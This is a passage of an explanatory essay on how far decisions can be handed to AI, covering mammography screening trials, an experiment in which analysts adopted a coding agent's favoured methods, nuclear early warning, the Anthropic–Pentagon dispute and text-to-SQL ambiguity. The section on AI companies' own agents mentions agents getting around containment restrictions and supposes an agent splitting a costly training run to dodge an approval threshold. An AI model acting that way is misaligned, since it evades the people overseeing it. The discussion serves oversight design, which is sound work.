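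| Decision | Standard reading | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| How many radiologists read the mammogram | Always two | One or two, depending on the software's score |
| Whether to recall the woman for further tests | Radiologists | Radiologists, with decision support |
| Whether she has cancer, and how to treat it | Her doctors, after further tests | Her doctors, after further tests |

In MASAI, the AI system therefore allocated radiologists' time. Radiologists still decided whether to recall a woman or tell her that her mammogram was clear, and at least one of them looked at every image.

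Choosing the number of readers is still a consequential decision, because a woman whose mammogram is read once loses the chance that a second radiologist will spot what the first missed. The score is also a prediction, so nobody could check it against a record beforehand, and the arrangement would have saved little time if a person had reviewed each assignment. A strict rule that machines answer data requests and people make decisions would have ruled out the trial.

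### More cancers found with less reading

The researchers first checked that the new arrangement was safe. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, this analysis covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.1 when they did not, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They recalled 2.2 per cent of women with AI's help and 2.0 per cent without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups. The researchers claimed only that detection had not declined.

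Later results were stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a 29 per cent increase. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, and false positives did not rise significantly.

If two radiologists read every mammogram, 1,000 women would need 2,000 readings. A 44 per cent reduction leaves 1,120. Since every mammogram was read at least once, only about 120 of the 1,000 can have had a second reading. This rough estimate shows how heavily the programme relied on the score.

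Detecting more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Doctors call finding these tumours overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. Most of the additional cancers in MASAI were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the panel considers a sign of real benefit. This is encouraging, though some small invasive tumours may also be harmless.

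A better test is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next screening is due. They include tumours that the radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later. If the software had sent too many mammograms that showed cancer to a single reader, interval cancers should have increased.

Interval cancers were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces them. The researchers had designed this part of the trial to test *non-inferiority*, meaning they chose a margin in advance and tested whether the new arrangement was worse by more than that. If the aim is to save radiologists' time, ruling out a serious deterioration may be enough.

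In the final results, *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, a statistically significant improvement. *Specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

The trial introduced the sorting and the decision support together, so it can't show which produced the gain. Removing second readings is unlikely to have found more cancers by itself, so the additional detections probably came from the decision support, or from radiologists looking harder at mammograms with high scores. If so, MASAI is good evidence for using AI to inform a person's decision about recall, as well as for using it to set how many radiologists read each mammogram.

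Studies without random assignment found similar results. The expert panel cites one in which detection rose by 17 per cent and reading workload fell by 34 per cent, and another in which detection rose by 18 per cent. These studies are weaker evidence because the women or the radiologists in the groups compared may have differed in other ways.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept both radiologists and added the software as an independent third reader. The radiologists didn't see its results. If its score passed a set level, the mammogram went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, three readings worked better than the usual two. This design is close to the recommendation by Paul Fitts and his colleagues, in their 1951 air-traffic report, that machines should monitor people. It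 protects the radiologists' independence but doesn't reduce the number of first readings they do.

### When help makes skilled people worse

Earlier software for reading mammograms did not always help. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which 50 professionals read cases with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used it. Competent prompts may help a weak reader, but bad ones can distract an expert, who can also be reassured when the software marks nothing.

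Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance on decisions and improve it on creative work. The combination also did better when the person alone outperformed the AI, presumably because that person could tell when to ignore it. The experiments predate the current generation of models, so the average is now mostly of historical interest. MASAI has since shown that a carefully designed combination can improve on the usual human reading of mammograms, though the trial had no group in which software read them alone.

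A person who relies on software may also lose the skill needed to check it. In colonoscopy, as in breast screening, randomised trials have found benefits from AI that highlights suspicious areas. But Budzyń and colleagues reported in a 2025 study of Polish clinics that, after the clinics introduced AI, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they did without it than they had before.

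The study compared colonoscopies before and after the change, so it doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. The patients may have been different, or the doctors may have been busier. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention when they knew the software was off. Researchers could get better evidence by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then testing all of them without it.

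If the effect is real, it weakens the case for keeping a person as a safeguard. A radiologist who has read scans with the software's help for years may not be much help when it fails, and trials that measure results only while the software is working would not reveal this. Regular sessions without AI would help maintain the skill and show whether it was declining.

### Experts who followed their agent

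In bail hearings and breast screening, people can easily recognise the software's advice as advice, whereas an AI agent gives advice in conversation, mixed in with the work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert makes the important decisions.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this with 50 analysts who specialise in estimating cause and effect. The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advice programme for farms and recommend whether to extend or end it. The programme was fictional, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. The analysts had to make four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity and whether to include every farm in a cooperative or only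 those that had enrolled.

Each choice had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had to argue for its option without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected if the agent had no influence. The rate would be the same if the agent had made 72 of every 100 choices and the analysts had made the other 28 themselves, agreeing with the agent by chance in half of them.

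Forming an opinion first only partly protected analysts from being swayed by the agent. Mediafax reports that those who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60 per cent of the time when it argued for the other option, and 6 per cent when it argued for theirs.

The analysts seemed more independent in their final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54 per cent recommended that, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured the alternative, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier choices predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. The choices about method shaped the numbers, and the analysts then drew a reasonable conclusion from them. Someone who watched only the final decision would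 have concluded that a person made it, which is the problem Zheng and colleagues described in research teams.

The analysts' own accounts would not have revealed the influence either. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter describes a similar result among estate agents, who valued houses after seeing listing prices that researchers had manipulated. The prices influenced the estate agents as much as they influenced students, but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly denied it.

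The analysts may still have done good work. Both options were defensible, and a sensible person with no strong view may accept a good argument. Only three of the 50 made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who worked without an agent. But those 11 had chosen to work without one and had less experience on average, so the comparison is not a fair test of the agent's value. The trial was also small, and Anthropic ran it on its own product.

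The greater risk arises when many people use the same agent. Fifty analysts working alone would lean in different directions on a difficult choice, and a reader comparing their reports would see the disagreement. If they all use an agent that leans one way, most of their reports may agree only because of the agent.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite the 86 per cent result as a reason for AI developers to measure how often their staff reject deliberately flawed proposals from agents. Like the planted loan applications, such a test would catch people who approve anything, but it would miss the deference in this trial, because neither option was flawed. To detect that deference, a company would have to randomly vary the agent's preferences, as Herdağdelen and colleagues did, or have two people work on the same question with agents that favoured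 different answers.

### Why screening suits delegation better than bail

The three trials differ in ways that affect how much a person can safely hand over.

| | Bail hearings | Choosing the number of readers | Choosing a method of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure the outcome? | Only for people released without cash bail | Largely, from cancers found at or between screenings | No, because both options are defensible |
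| Does feedback arrive? | Yes for false negatives, never for false positives | Yes, over the following months and years | Rarely |
| Can anyone undo a mistake? | Nobody can give back days in jail | A radiologist can still recall the woman, but a missed cancer may grow | Yes, by repeating the analysis |
| What kind of question is it? | A prediction, plus a weighing of liberty against risk | Mostly a prediction | A professional judgement |

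A screening programme can discover that it has delegated too much by tracking interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, and by having a second radiologist read a random sample of low-scoring mammograms to see what the first one missed. A court can't easily do the same, because it would have to release a random sample of the people it considers dangerous, and a mistake could get someone killed. Without such an experiment, an overly harsh formula may look successful for years, because no one sees that the people jailed unnecessarily would have been safe to release.

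Mistakes in screening are only partly reversible. A false alarm usually ends with further tests, which are frightening but limited, while a missed cancer can be fatal. The delegation in MASAI is tolerable because the remaining radiologist still looks at the image and can recall the woman if the score is wrong. If a formula set bail by itself, nobody would check its decision before the person went to jail.

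Screening also involves values. A radiologist who recalls more women will find more cancers and frighten more healthy people, and mammograms can't determine how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer found. But both kinds of mistake harm the women who attend, and they can decline the invitation. In a bail hearing, an overly harsh decision harms the defendant, who can't opt out, while an overly lenient one may harm a victim who doesn't know the hearing concerns her.

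People who think algorithms predict better than judges could therefore accept an arrangement in which the algorithm ranks defendants by risk, while legislators or judges publicly decide how much risk justifies detention and answer for that choice. The Dane County formula already contains such a threshold, but the judge sees only the resulting recommendation. Separating the threshold from the ranking would make the value judgement easier to challenge, although a trial would still have to show that the ranking was good enough to rely on.

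## Nuclear launch and other decisions reserved outright for people

Several governments have reserved nuclear launch decisions for people. A mistaken launch could kill millions, and nobody can call a ballistic missile back. These governments decided this without evidence like that from the bail and breast-screening trials, and there will never be any, because nobody can run a randomised trial of launch decisions.

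### What governments have promised

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. This is a political statement, not a treaty. It doesn't define "human control", and neither country agreed to inspections.

The United States, Britain and France had promised more in 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. Because it includes "informing", the commitment covers the warnings that reach a leader as well as the order to fire. Russia had made no equivalent pledge by the time of the Lima meeting, although American officials had publicly urged it to.

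In 2023, members of both houses of the US Congress introduced a bill to bar federal spending on any autonomous system that launched nuclear weapons, or selected targets for them, without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it. The defence authorisation act for 2025 instead includes a statement of US policy, with no penalty attached, that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

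In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia did not support it. In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that AI could "move so fast that people can no longer follow what's happening", as Pistillo and colleagues quote him. He was speaking about AI in general, and such a briefing creates no obligations.

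| Statement or law | What it covers | Whom it binds | Can anyone verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Informing and executing nuclear decisions | The three governments, politically | No |
| Biden and Xi's statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The two governments, politically | No |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | The US government, as a statement of policy | Congress can question officials |
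| UN resolution, 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | Nobody | No |

These promises would be hard to verify even if governments wanted to. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't tell from outside whether a person or a program issued an order. No nuclear power is likely to let a rival read its command software, and engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. The promises are believable mainly because leaders have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons.

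### The false alarm of 1983

All these promises cover the final order, but only the 2022 paper clearly extends to the information behind it. A warning system can influence that order even though it only reports whether missiles are on their way, which seems to fit the advice to use machines for data. Once it reports an attack, the leader has limited time to decide and little other information.

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow. The computer reported that a satellite had detected the launch of an American intercontinental missile, then four more. It gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors, who would inform the Soviet leadership. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so the leaders would have had only minutes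 to decide whether to fire back.

Petrov reported a false alarm. He later gave several reasons:

- He had learned to expect an American first strike to be massive, and five missiles made little sense.
- The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it.
- Operators who watched the satellite images could not see any missiles.
- Ground radar did not confirm the attack.

He was not certain, and later put the odds at about even. He knew he had been right only after the missiles would have landed. Investigators traced the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

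To see why the size of the attack mattered, suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an American attack on any night is 1 in 10,000, and that one attack in 100 would begin with only a few missiles. Suppose the satellites also falsely report a few missiles on one night in 1,000. In a million nights, there would be one real attack of this kind and 1,000 false reports, so an officer who saw five missiles should be almost sure that the warning was false.

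Now suppose the system falsely reports hundreds of missiles on one night in 100,000. In the same million nights, there would be 99 real attacks on that scale and ten false reports. An officer who reasoned as Petrov did would conclude that the attack was probably real. In November 1979, a training program made American screens show a large Soviet attack. Petrov's main reason for doubt would not have helped the officers, who found the mistake by checking with the satellites and radars directly.

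A rule that only the Soviet leader could order a launch would not have affected Petrov's choice, because he was deciding what to report. If he had passed the warning on, the leader would still have decided whether to launch, but with only a few minutes to act on a false report marked as highly reliable. A warning officer who must forward every computer warning adds no protection, but one who can compare it with other evidence may stop a false alarm before it reaches anyone who can order a launch.

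### Whether better warning systems would give leaders more time

The same history supports using more technology. Soviet engineers later reduced the risk of a similar error by comparing the satellites' reports with those of a satellite in a different orbit. Software that combined data from many sensors could reject false alarms more reliably and confirm a real attack sooner.

Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, analysts need eight minutes to confirm the warning, and sending a launch order takes seven, which leaves the leader 15 minutes to decide. If software confirms the warning in three minutes, the leader has 20. If the missile comes from a nearby submarine and takes 12 minutes, the leader has two minutes with the software and none without it.

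This is a good argument for faster analysis, but the extra minutes help only if someone uses them to look for mistakes. A leader who sees a confident report could instead decide at once. The software would have no real nuclear attacks to learn from, so engineers would have to train and test it on simulations, which may not include anything like sunlight on clouds. And if governments used AI to predict an attack before any launch, they might be tempted to strike first on the basis of a guess.

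AI in early warning is therefore easiest to defend when it adds a source that people can compare with others. It is more dangerous when it merges all the sensor data into a single assessment, because the officer can no longer see, for example, that the satellite shows five missiles and the radar shows none.

### Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons

Few people argue that software should order a nuclear launch. Governments and companies disagree much more about conventional weapons, as the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, shows. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models in military operations since 2024. In January 2026 it asked for unrestricted use for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to let the department use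 Claude for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without any human involvement. He supported partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he argued that current AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, that without proper oversight they could not be trusted to exercise the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails did not exist. He wrote that the department declined Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability.

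Better models would therefore weaken most of this objection. But he considers mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values however well the software works.

The department argued mainly that companies should not decide how the military operates. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (reported by Common Dreams). Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, objected in a statement from the institute to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". Amodei replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that operational decisions belong to the military and that his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

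A contract that allowed the Pentagon every lawful use of an AI system would restrict less than it appears to, because no US law bans fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive reissued in 2023 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department wrote that directive and can rewrite it, so the contract's limit would be whatever the department's policy was at the time. At the UN, government experts have spent years negotiating over autonomous weapons under a weapons treaty, but they work by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule.

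### What human control of a weapon could mean

Both sides could accept the phrase "human control" and still disagree about three ways of using the same armed drone:

| Arrangement | What the officer chooses | What the software chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each strike | Whether to hit this vehicle | Which vehicles to propose |
| Approval of an area | To attack any tank in one valley for the next hour | Which objects are tanks, and when to fire |
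| Open-ended activation | To switch the system on | Every target, for as long as it runs |

The last arrangement is fully autonomous under Amodei's definition. The second probably is too, since the software selects and engages each target, but a commander could argue that he made the real decision when he chose the valley and the time. This resembles the letting agency's seven-day rule, although the drone has to recognise a tank rather than check a ledger.

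The first arrangement clearly has a human in the loop, but approval may still mean little. According to The Straits Times, systems that leave the final decision to people can vastly increase the number of possible targets and cut the time between detection and attack to minutes or even seconds. If software proposes 960 targets in an eight-hour shift, the officer has 30 seconds for each. That is three times as long as the Cigna doctor had for each claim, but a mistake would kill someone.

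During the conflict with Iran, the US military confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools and said that people made the final decisions. The statement shows who approved the strikes but not how long they had, what evidence they saw or how often they refused.

### The court case over the blacklisting

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and made the formal determination on 3 March. The designation bars the company from military contracts and keeps other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The judges who considered the case in April attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026).

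Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached different conclusions about them. In August a federal court in California rejected one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the second law as not requiring a hostile motive from the supplier. The government showed that researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions it would not answer. Anthropic had also objected that an operation under consideration would break Claude's terms of use. The majority found it reasonable to fear that the model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cause deaths.

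The evidence has weaknesses. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent. At the hearing in May, she had called the decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

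On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling could discourage developers from setting safeguards at all (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

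None of these rulings settles whether software may choose whom to kill. Thayer is right that a supplier is poorly suited to set limits on this, since voters can't remove its executives and the department can switch to a competitor with looser terms. But a limit that the department sets for itself isn't secure either. Congress could pass a law that binds the department and every supplier, as the failed 2023 bill would have done for nuclear weapons.

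### Decisions that AI companies keep from their own agents

AI companies face a similar question about their own work, because agents now do much of the research that produces new models. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, use "authorisation" to mean approving decisions that, if wrong, would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects. Examples include starting a costly training run, releasing a model and weakening the monitoring of agents. Senior staff still make these decisions, but companies have not said clearly which ones they will always reserve for people. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not yet said which.

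The people in charge also depend on agents for information about events, much as a leader depends on a warning system. Agents help to summarise, filter and analyse the results of safety tests. Each week, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work, and people read about 50 of them. An executive who approves a release because of a reassuring summary may never see the evidence that would have changed her mind.

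In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues proposed that a US government standards centre set up a task force to write disclosure rules for AI companies. The rules could require companies to report which decisions they reserve for people, how well those people exercise their own judgement, and every case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision.

A list of decisions reserved for people would be easy to publish but also easy to get around. If a company reserved any training run that costs more than $10 million, an agent could start 20 related runs at $600,000 each and spend $12 million without asking anyone. The list would have to cover the combined cost of related runs, and the company would need access controls to stop an agent from exceeding the limit.

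The plan would measure judgement by planting flawed proposals and counting how many the reviewers reject. American airport security uses a similar method, projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. But screeners look at thousands of bags, while a company may release only a few models a year. If a company planted three flawed proposals, an executive who catches 70 per cent of them on average would still catch all three about a third of the time, and the company could report a perfect score. Planted flaws also would not reveal the kind of deference that analysts showed when they chose their agent's option 86 per cent of the time.

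Reports of failures would be the most direct evidence, since agents have already got around restrictions meant to contain them. But a company can report only the failures it notices, so one with poor monitoring could look safer than one with good monitoring. Outside examiners, whom Pistillo and colleagues also recommend, would make the figures easier to trust.

### Lessons from administrative law

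Legislatures have long delegated decisions to bodies that know more than they do and may not share their aims. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that the rules for government agencies offer lessons for delegating AI governance to AI systems. He draws mainly on American law, under which Congress creates expert agencies and courts review what those agencies do.

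One lesson from how Congress delegates to agencies is that delegation should have a limited purpose. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and be especially explicit when it delegates questions of major importance. Caputo suggests that people might have to design, or closely supervise the design of, some rules, including critical risk thresholds and rules for autonomous AI in the military.

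Procedure can partly make up for a lack of expertise. A judge may not know whether a pollution limit is correct, but she can ask whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons rather than ones invented afterwards. Agencies must also let people affected by a proposed rule comment on it, which gives the agency information it may lack and makes the result more legitimate. Caputo would similarly require AI systems to give reasons and respond to public comments.

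He doesn't want people to keep every decision, because refusing expert help also has drawbacks. For example, an AI system could research and propose a threshold for when a model needs a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject it. He would give the system more freedom to allocate a company's limited staff and budget for testing models, with explanations and human approval for very large shifts. In both cases the system would do much more than answer data requests.

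The comparison between AI systems and officials is weakest where it depends on the reasons they give. An AI system can produce a fluent explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes researchers can check such explanations by examining a model's internal workings or monitoring its written reasoning, which might eventually reveal more than anyone can learn about an official's motives. At present, developers can't reliably rule out that a model is hiding its aims.

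The Anthropic case also shows that these rules don't always restrain people. The former officials argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and supplied the reasons later, which the rule about true reasons is supposed to prevent, but the majority still upheld his decision. Caputo presents his analysis as preliminary and admits that administrative law often fits AI badly. An agency at least answers to a separate legislature and courts, whereas an AI company that delegates to its own agents usually writes the rules, judges whether the agents followed them and decides what to tell the public.

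## Questions put to a database in plain language

Common advice is to reserve decisions for people and use AI systems to answer clear questions about data. Databases should suit this well, because the records sit in named tables and anyone with access can check them. Staff can now type a question in plain language and have a language model write the database query. But when the model misreads the question, the query usually returns a plausible number rather than an error message.

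### How a question becomes a query

Researchers call this task text-to-SQL, after SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In the usual set-up, which *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) describes, the model receives a question, a description of the database and any supporting documents, and produces a query. Suppose the manager of a gym asks on 14 May 2026, "How many active customers did we lose last quarter?" The work has roughly six steps:

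1. The model reads the structure of the database, meaning the names of the tables and their columns. It may not see any of the records.
2. It chooses tables. The gym might have separate ones for customers, payments and visits.
3. It maps the words of the question to columns, for example "lose" to a column of dates on which people cancelled.
4. It writes the query.
5. The database runs the query and returns a result.
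6. The model puts the result into a sentence, such as "You lost 4 active customers last quarter."

Only the fifth step produces error messages. If the model's query names a column that doesn't exist, the database rejects it and the model can try again. If the model picks the wrong date column in the third step, the query runs without an error. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, call this a silent choice. The answer repeats the manager's own words, so she has no reason to suspect that the model understood them differently.

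Combining tables can also produce errors that are easy to miss. One question in BIRD, a widely used set of test questions about databases, is how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a particular bank. Combining the tables can produce several rows for one account. Xu and colleagues found that counting the rows gives 2,260, while counting each account once gives 55. BIRD's official answer is 2,260, although someone asking about accounts presumably wants 55.

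### One question about ten customers

Suppose the gym's customer table has ten rows. Paying customers must give a month's notice, while a free trial ends the day the customer cancels.

| Customer | Membership | Last visit | Notice given | Membership ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paid | 30 Nov 2025 | 12 Jan 2026 | 12 Feb 2026 |
| 2 | Paid | 18 Dec 2025 | 9 Mar 2026 | 9 Apr 2026 |
| 3 | Paid | 22 Mar 2026 | 16 Mar 2026 | 16 Apr 2026 |
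| 4 | Paid | 4 Oct 2025 | 25 Mar 2026 | 25 Apr 2026 |
| 5 | Paid | 2 Dec 2025 | 10 Dec 2025 | 10 Jan 2026 |
| 6 | Paid | 30 Apr 2026 | 7 Apr 2026 | 7 May 2026 |
| 7 | Paid | 15 Sep 2025 | 13 Apr 2026 | 13 May 2026 |
| 8 | Trial | 5 Mar 2026 | 6 Mar 2026 | 6 Mar 2026 |
| 9 | Paid | 11 May 2026 | – | – |
| 10 | Paid | 21 Aug 2025 | – | – |

Three expressions in the manager's question each have at least two reasonable readings:

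- An "active" customer could be one with a paid membership, or one who has visited at least once in 2026.
- The gym could "lose" a customer when he gives notice, or when his membership ends.
- "Last quarter" could be January to March, the last full calendar quarter, or February to April, the last full quarter of a financial year that starts in February.

A model that chose the first reading each time would write something like this:

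```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM customers
WHERE membership = 'paid'
  AND notice_given BETWEEN '2026-01-01' AND '2026-03-31';
```

The query returns 4. Replacing `notice_given` with `membership_ended` gives 2, again without an error. The table shows the count for each of the eight combinations, with the customers counted in brackets.

| "Lose" | "Last quarter" | "Active" means paid | "Active" means visited in 2026 |
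|---|---|---|---|
| Gave notice | January–March | 4 (1, 2, 3, 4) | 2 (3, 8) |
| Gave notice | February–April | 5 (2, 3, 4, 6, 7) | 3 (3, 6, 8) |
| Membership ended | January–March | 2 (1, 5) | 1 (8) |
| Membership ended | February–April | 4 (1, 2, 3, 4) | 2 (3, 8) |

All eight queries are valid, and together they return every whole number from one to five, so a manager whose bonus depends on keeping customers could truthfully report the lowest number.

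She can narrow the question by defining one expression at a time.

| Wording | Answers still possible |
|---|---|
| "How many active customers did we lose last quarter?" | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| "How many active customers did we lose from 1 February to 30 April 2026?" | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| "How many active customers had a membership that ended from 1 February to 30 April 2026?" | 2, 4 |
| "How many customers had a paid membership that ended from 1 February to 30 April 2026?" | 4 |

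The right definition depends on why she is asking. If she wants to forecast income, she should use the date when payments stop. If she wants to know whether a price rise in March drove people away, she should count notices given after the announcement. The model can't determine her purpose from the table.

### How to write a bounded request

The same approach works for most questions about records. The person asking should state six things.

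| Part | What to state | At the gym |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The table or file, and its date | The customer table on 14 May 2026 |
| Entity | What to count or list | Customers, each counted once, even if they left, rejoined and left again |
| Measure | What to calculate | The number whose membership ended |
| Unit | People, pounds, days or per cent | People |
| Period | First and last day, and whether both count | 1 February to 30 April 2026, inclusive |
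| Filters | What to leave out | Free trials |

The rest of the request concerns the reply. The full version might read:

> Use only the customers table. Count each customer once if their membership type is "paid" and their membership ended between 1 February and 30 April 2026, inclusive. Return the count, the customer numbers, the query you ran and the number of rows it matched. Also report how many paid customers have no end date. If no rows match, write "no matching rows" and give the latest end date in the table. If any part of this request has more than one reasonable meaning, list the meanings instead of returning a count. Do not estimate missing values, explain the result or recommend anything.

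The query lets a colleague who knows SQL check how the question was interpreted, and the row count helps someone who doesn't. A reply of 55 accounts from 2,260 rows would at least make the manager ask why the numbers differ. The latest end date helps her tell whether nobody left that quarter or the gym hasn't finished entering the data. Two paid customers have no end date, and she can check whether both are still members or a receptionist forgot to record that they left.

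The ban on explanations stops the model from adding that customers left because of the price. That claim may be right, but nobody could check it against the table, which has no column for reasons.

One test of the wording is whether two competent clerks, working separately with the same table, would return the same answer. Most people can apply it in their heads before sending a request. The test works better if the imagined clerks come from different departments, because colleagues often share unwritten habits. People who write benchmark questions share them too. When a question asks for an extreme value and several rows tie, the official answers in BIRD and an older benchmark, Spider, return a single row more than 90 per cent of the time. But in two older sets of questions that Spider imported, Xu and colleagues found a single row in only 21 of 247 cases. Two clerks trained on BIRD would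 give the same single name for "the tallest superhero" and miss the fact that two heroes tie.

The test also can't show that a question is worth asking. Two clerks would have agreed on a Robodebt recipient's annual income, but her entitlement depended on what she earned each fortnight.

This is a lot of work for a single number. It is worthwhile when someone will act on the answer or repeat it to others, but not for a quick look at how busy Tuesday was. If the gym runs the same request every month, it also has to write it only once.

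### Words that hide a decision

Some requests are still unclear after the person has named a table and a period, because words such as "best", "suspicious" and "eligible" depend on a judgement that nobody has made.

| Request | What it leaves to the model | Request after a person has chosen |
|---|---|---|
| "Who are our best customers?" | Whether spending, visits or loyalty matters most | "List the 20 customers who paid most from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, and anyone tied for 20th" |
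| "Which refund claims look suspicious?" | What suggests fraud, and how many honest people to question | "List claims above £200 from customers who received at least two refunds in the previous 12 months" |
| "Who is eligible for the hardship rate?" | How to interpret the gym's policy | "List applicants whose file records a benefit letter dated within the past three months" |

Any model will answer the requests in the first column, but if it picks the criteria, it has made most of the decision, even if it states them and they are sensible. The requests in the last column are data requests, but someone still made a judgement by choosing £200 or three months, as the letting agency's manager did with her seven-day rule. The gym should record who chose the criterion and when, so that a customer who objects to it knows whom to ask.

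A model can still help by suggesting criteria. The manager could ask it for four definitions of "suspicious", run each one to see how many customers it would flag, and then choose. Asking for several definitions is safer than asking for a recommendation, because analysts readily adopted the methods that an Anthropic agent favoured.

Precise criteria can miss relevant facts. "Paid most" is easy to check, but it leaves out the retired teacher on the cheapest membership who has brought in a dozen friends. A customer who meets the fraud criterion may just have had three classes cancelled. The manager can use the list to choose which claims to look at, but she needs to read them before she accuses anyone.

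### What exact wording is worth

Xu and colleagues tested how much failure comes from the wording of the question. They gave four current models 100 BIRD questions, first in their original wording and then as exact descriptions that their software generated from the official queries. The models answered 49 to 74 per cent correctly from the original wording and 96 to 100 per cent from the exact descriptions. A manager who worded questions carefully would gain less, because the descriptions specified the columns and the steps of the calculation. Still, these models can write nearly all of the queries when told exactly what to calculate.

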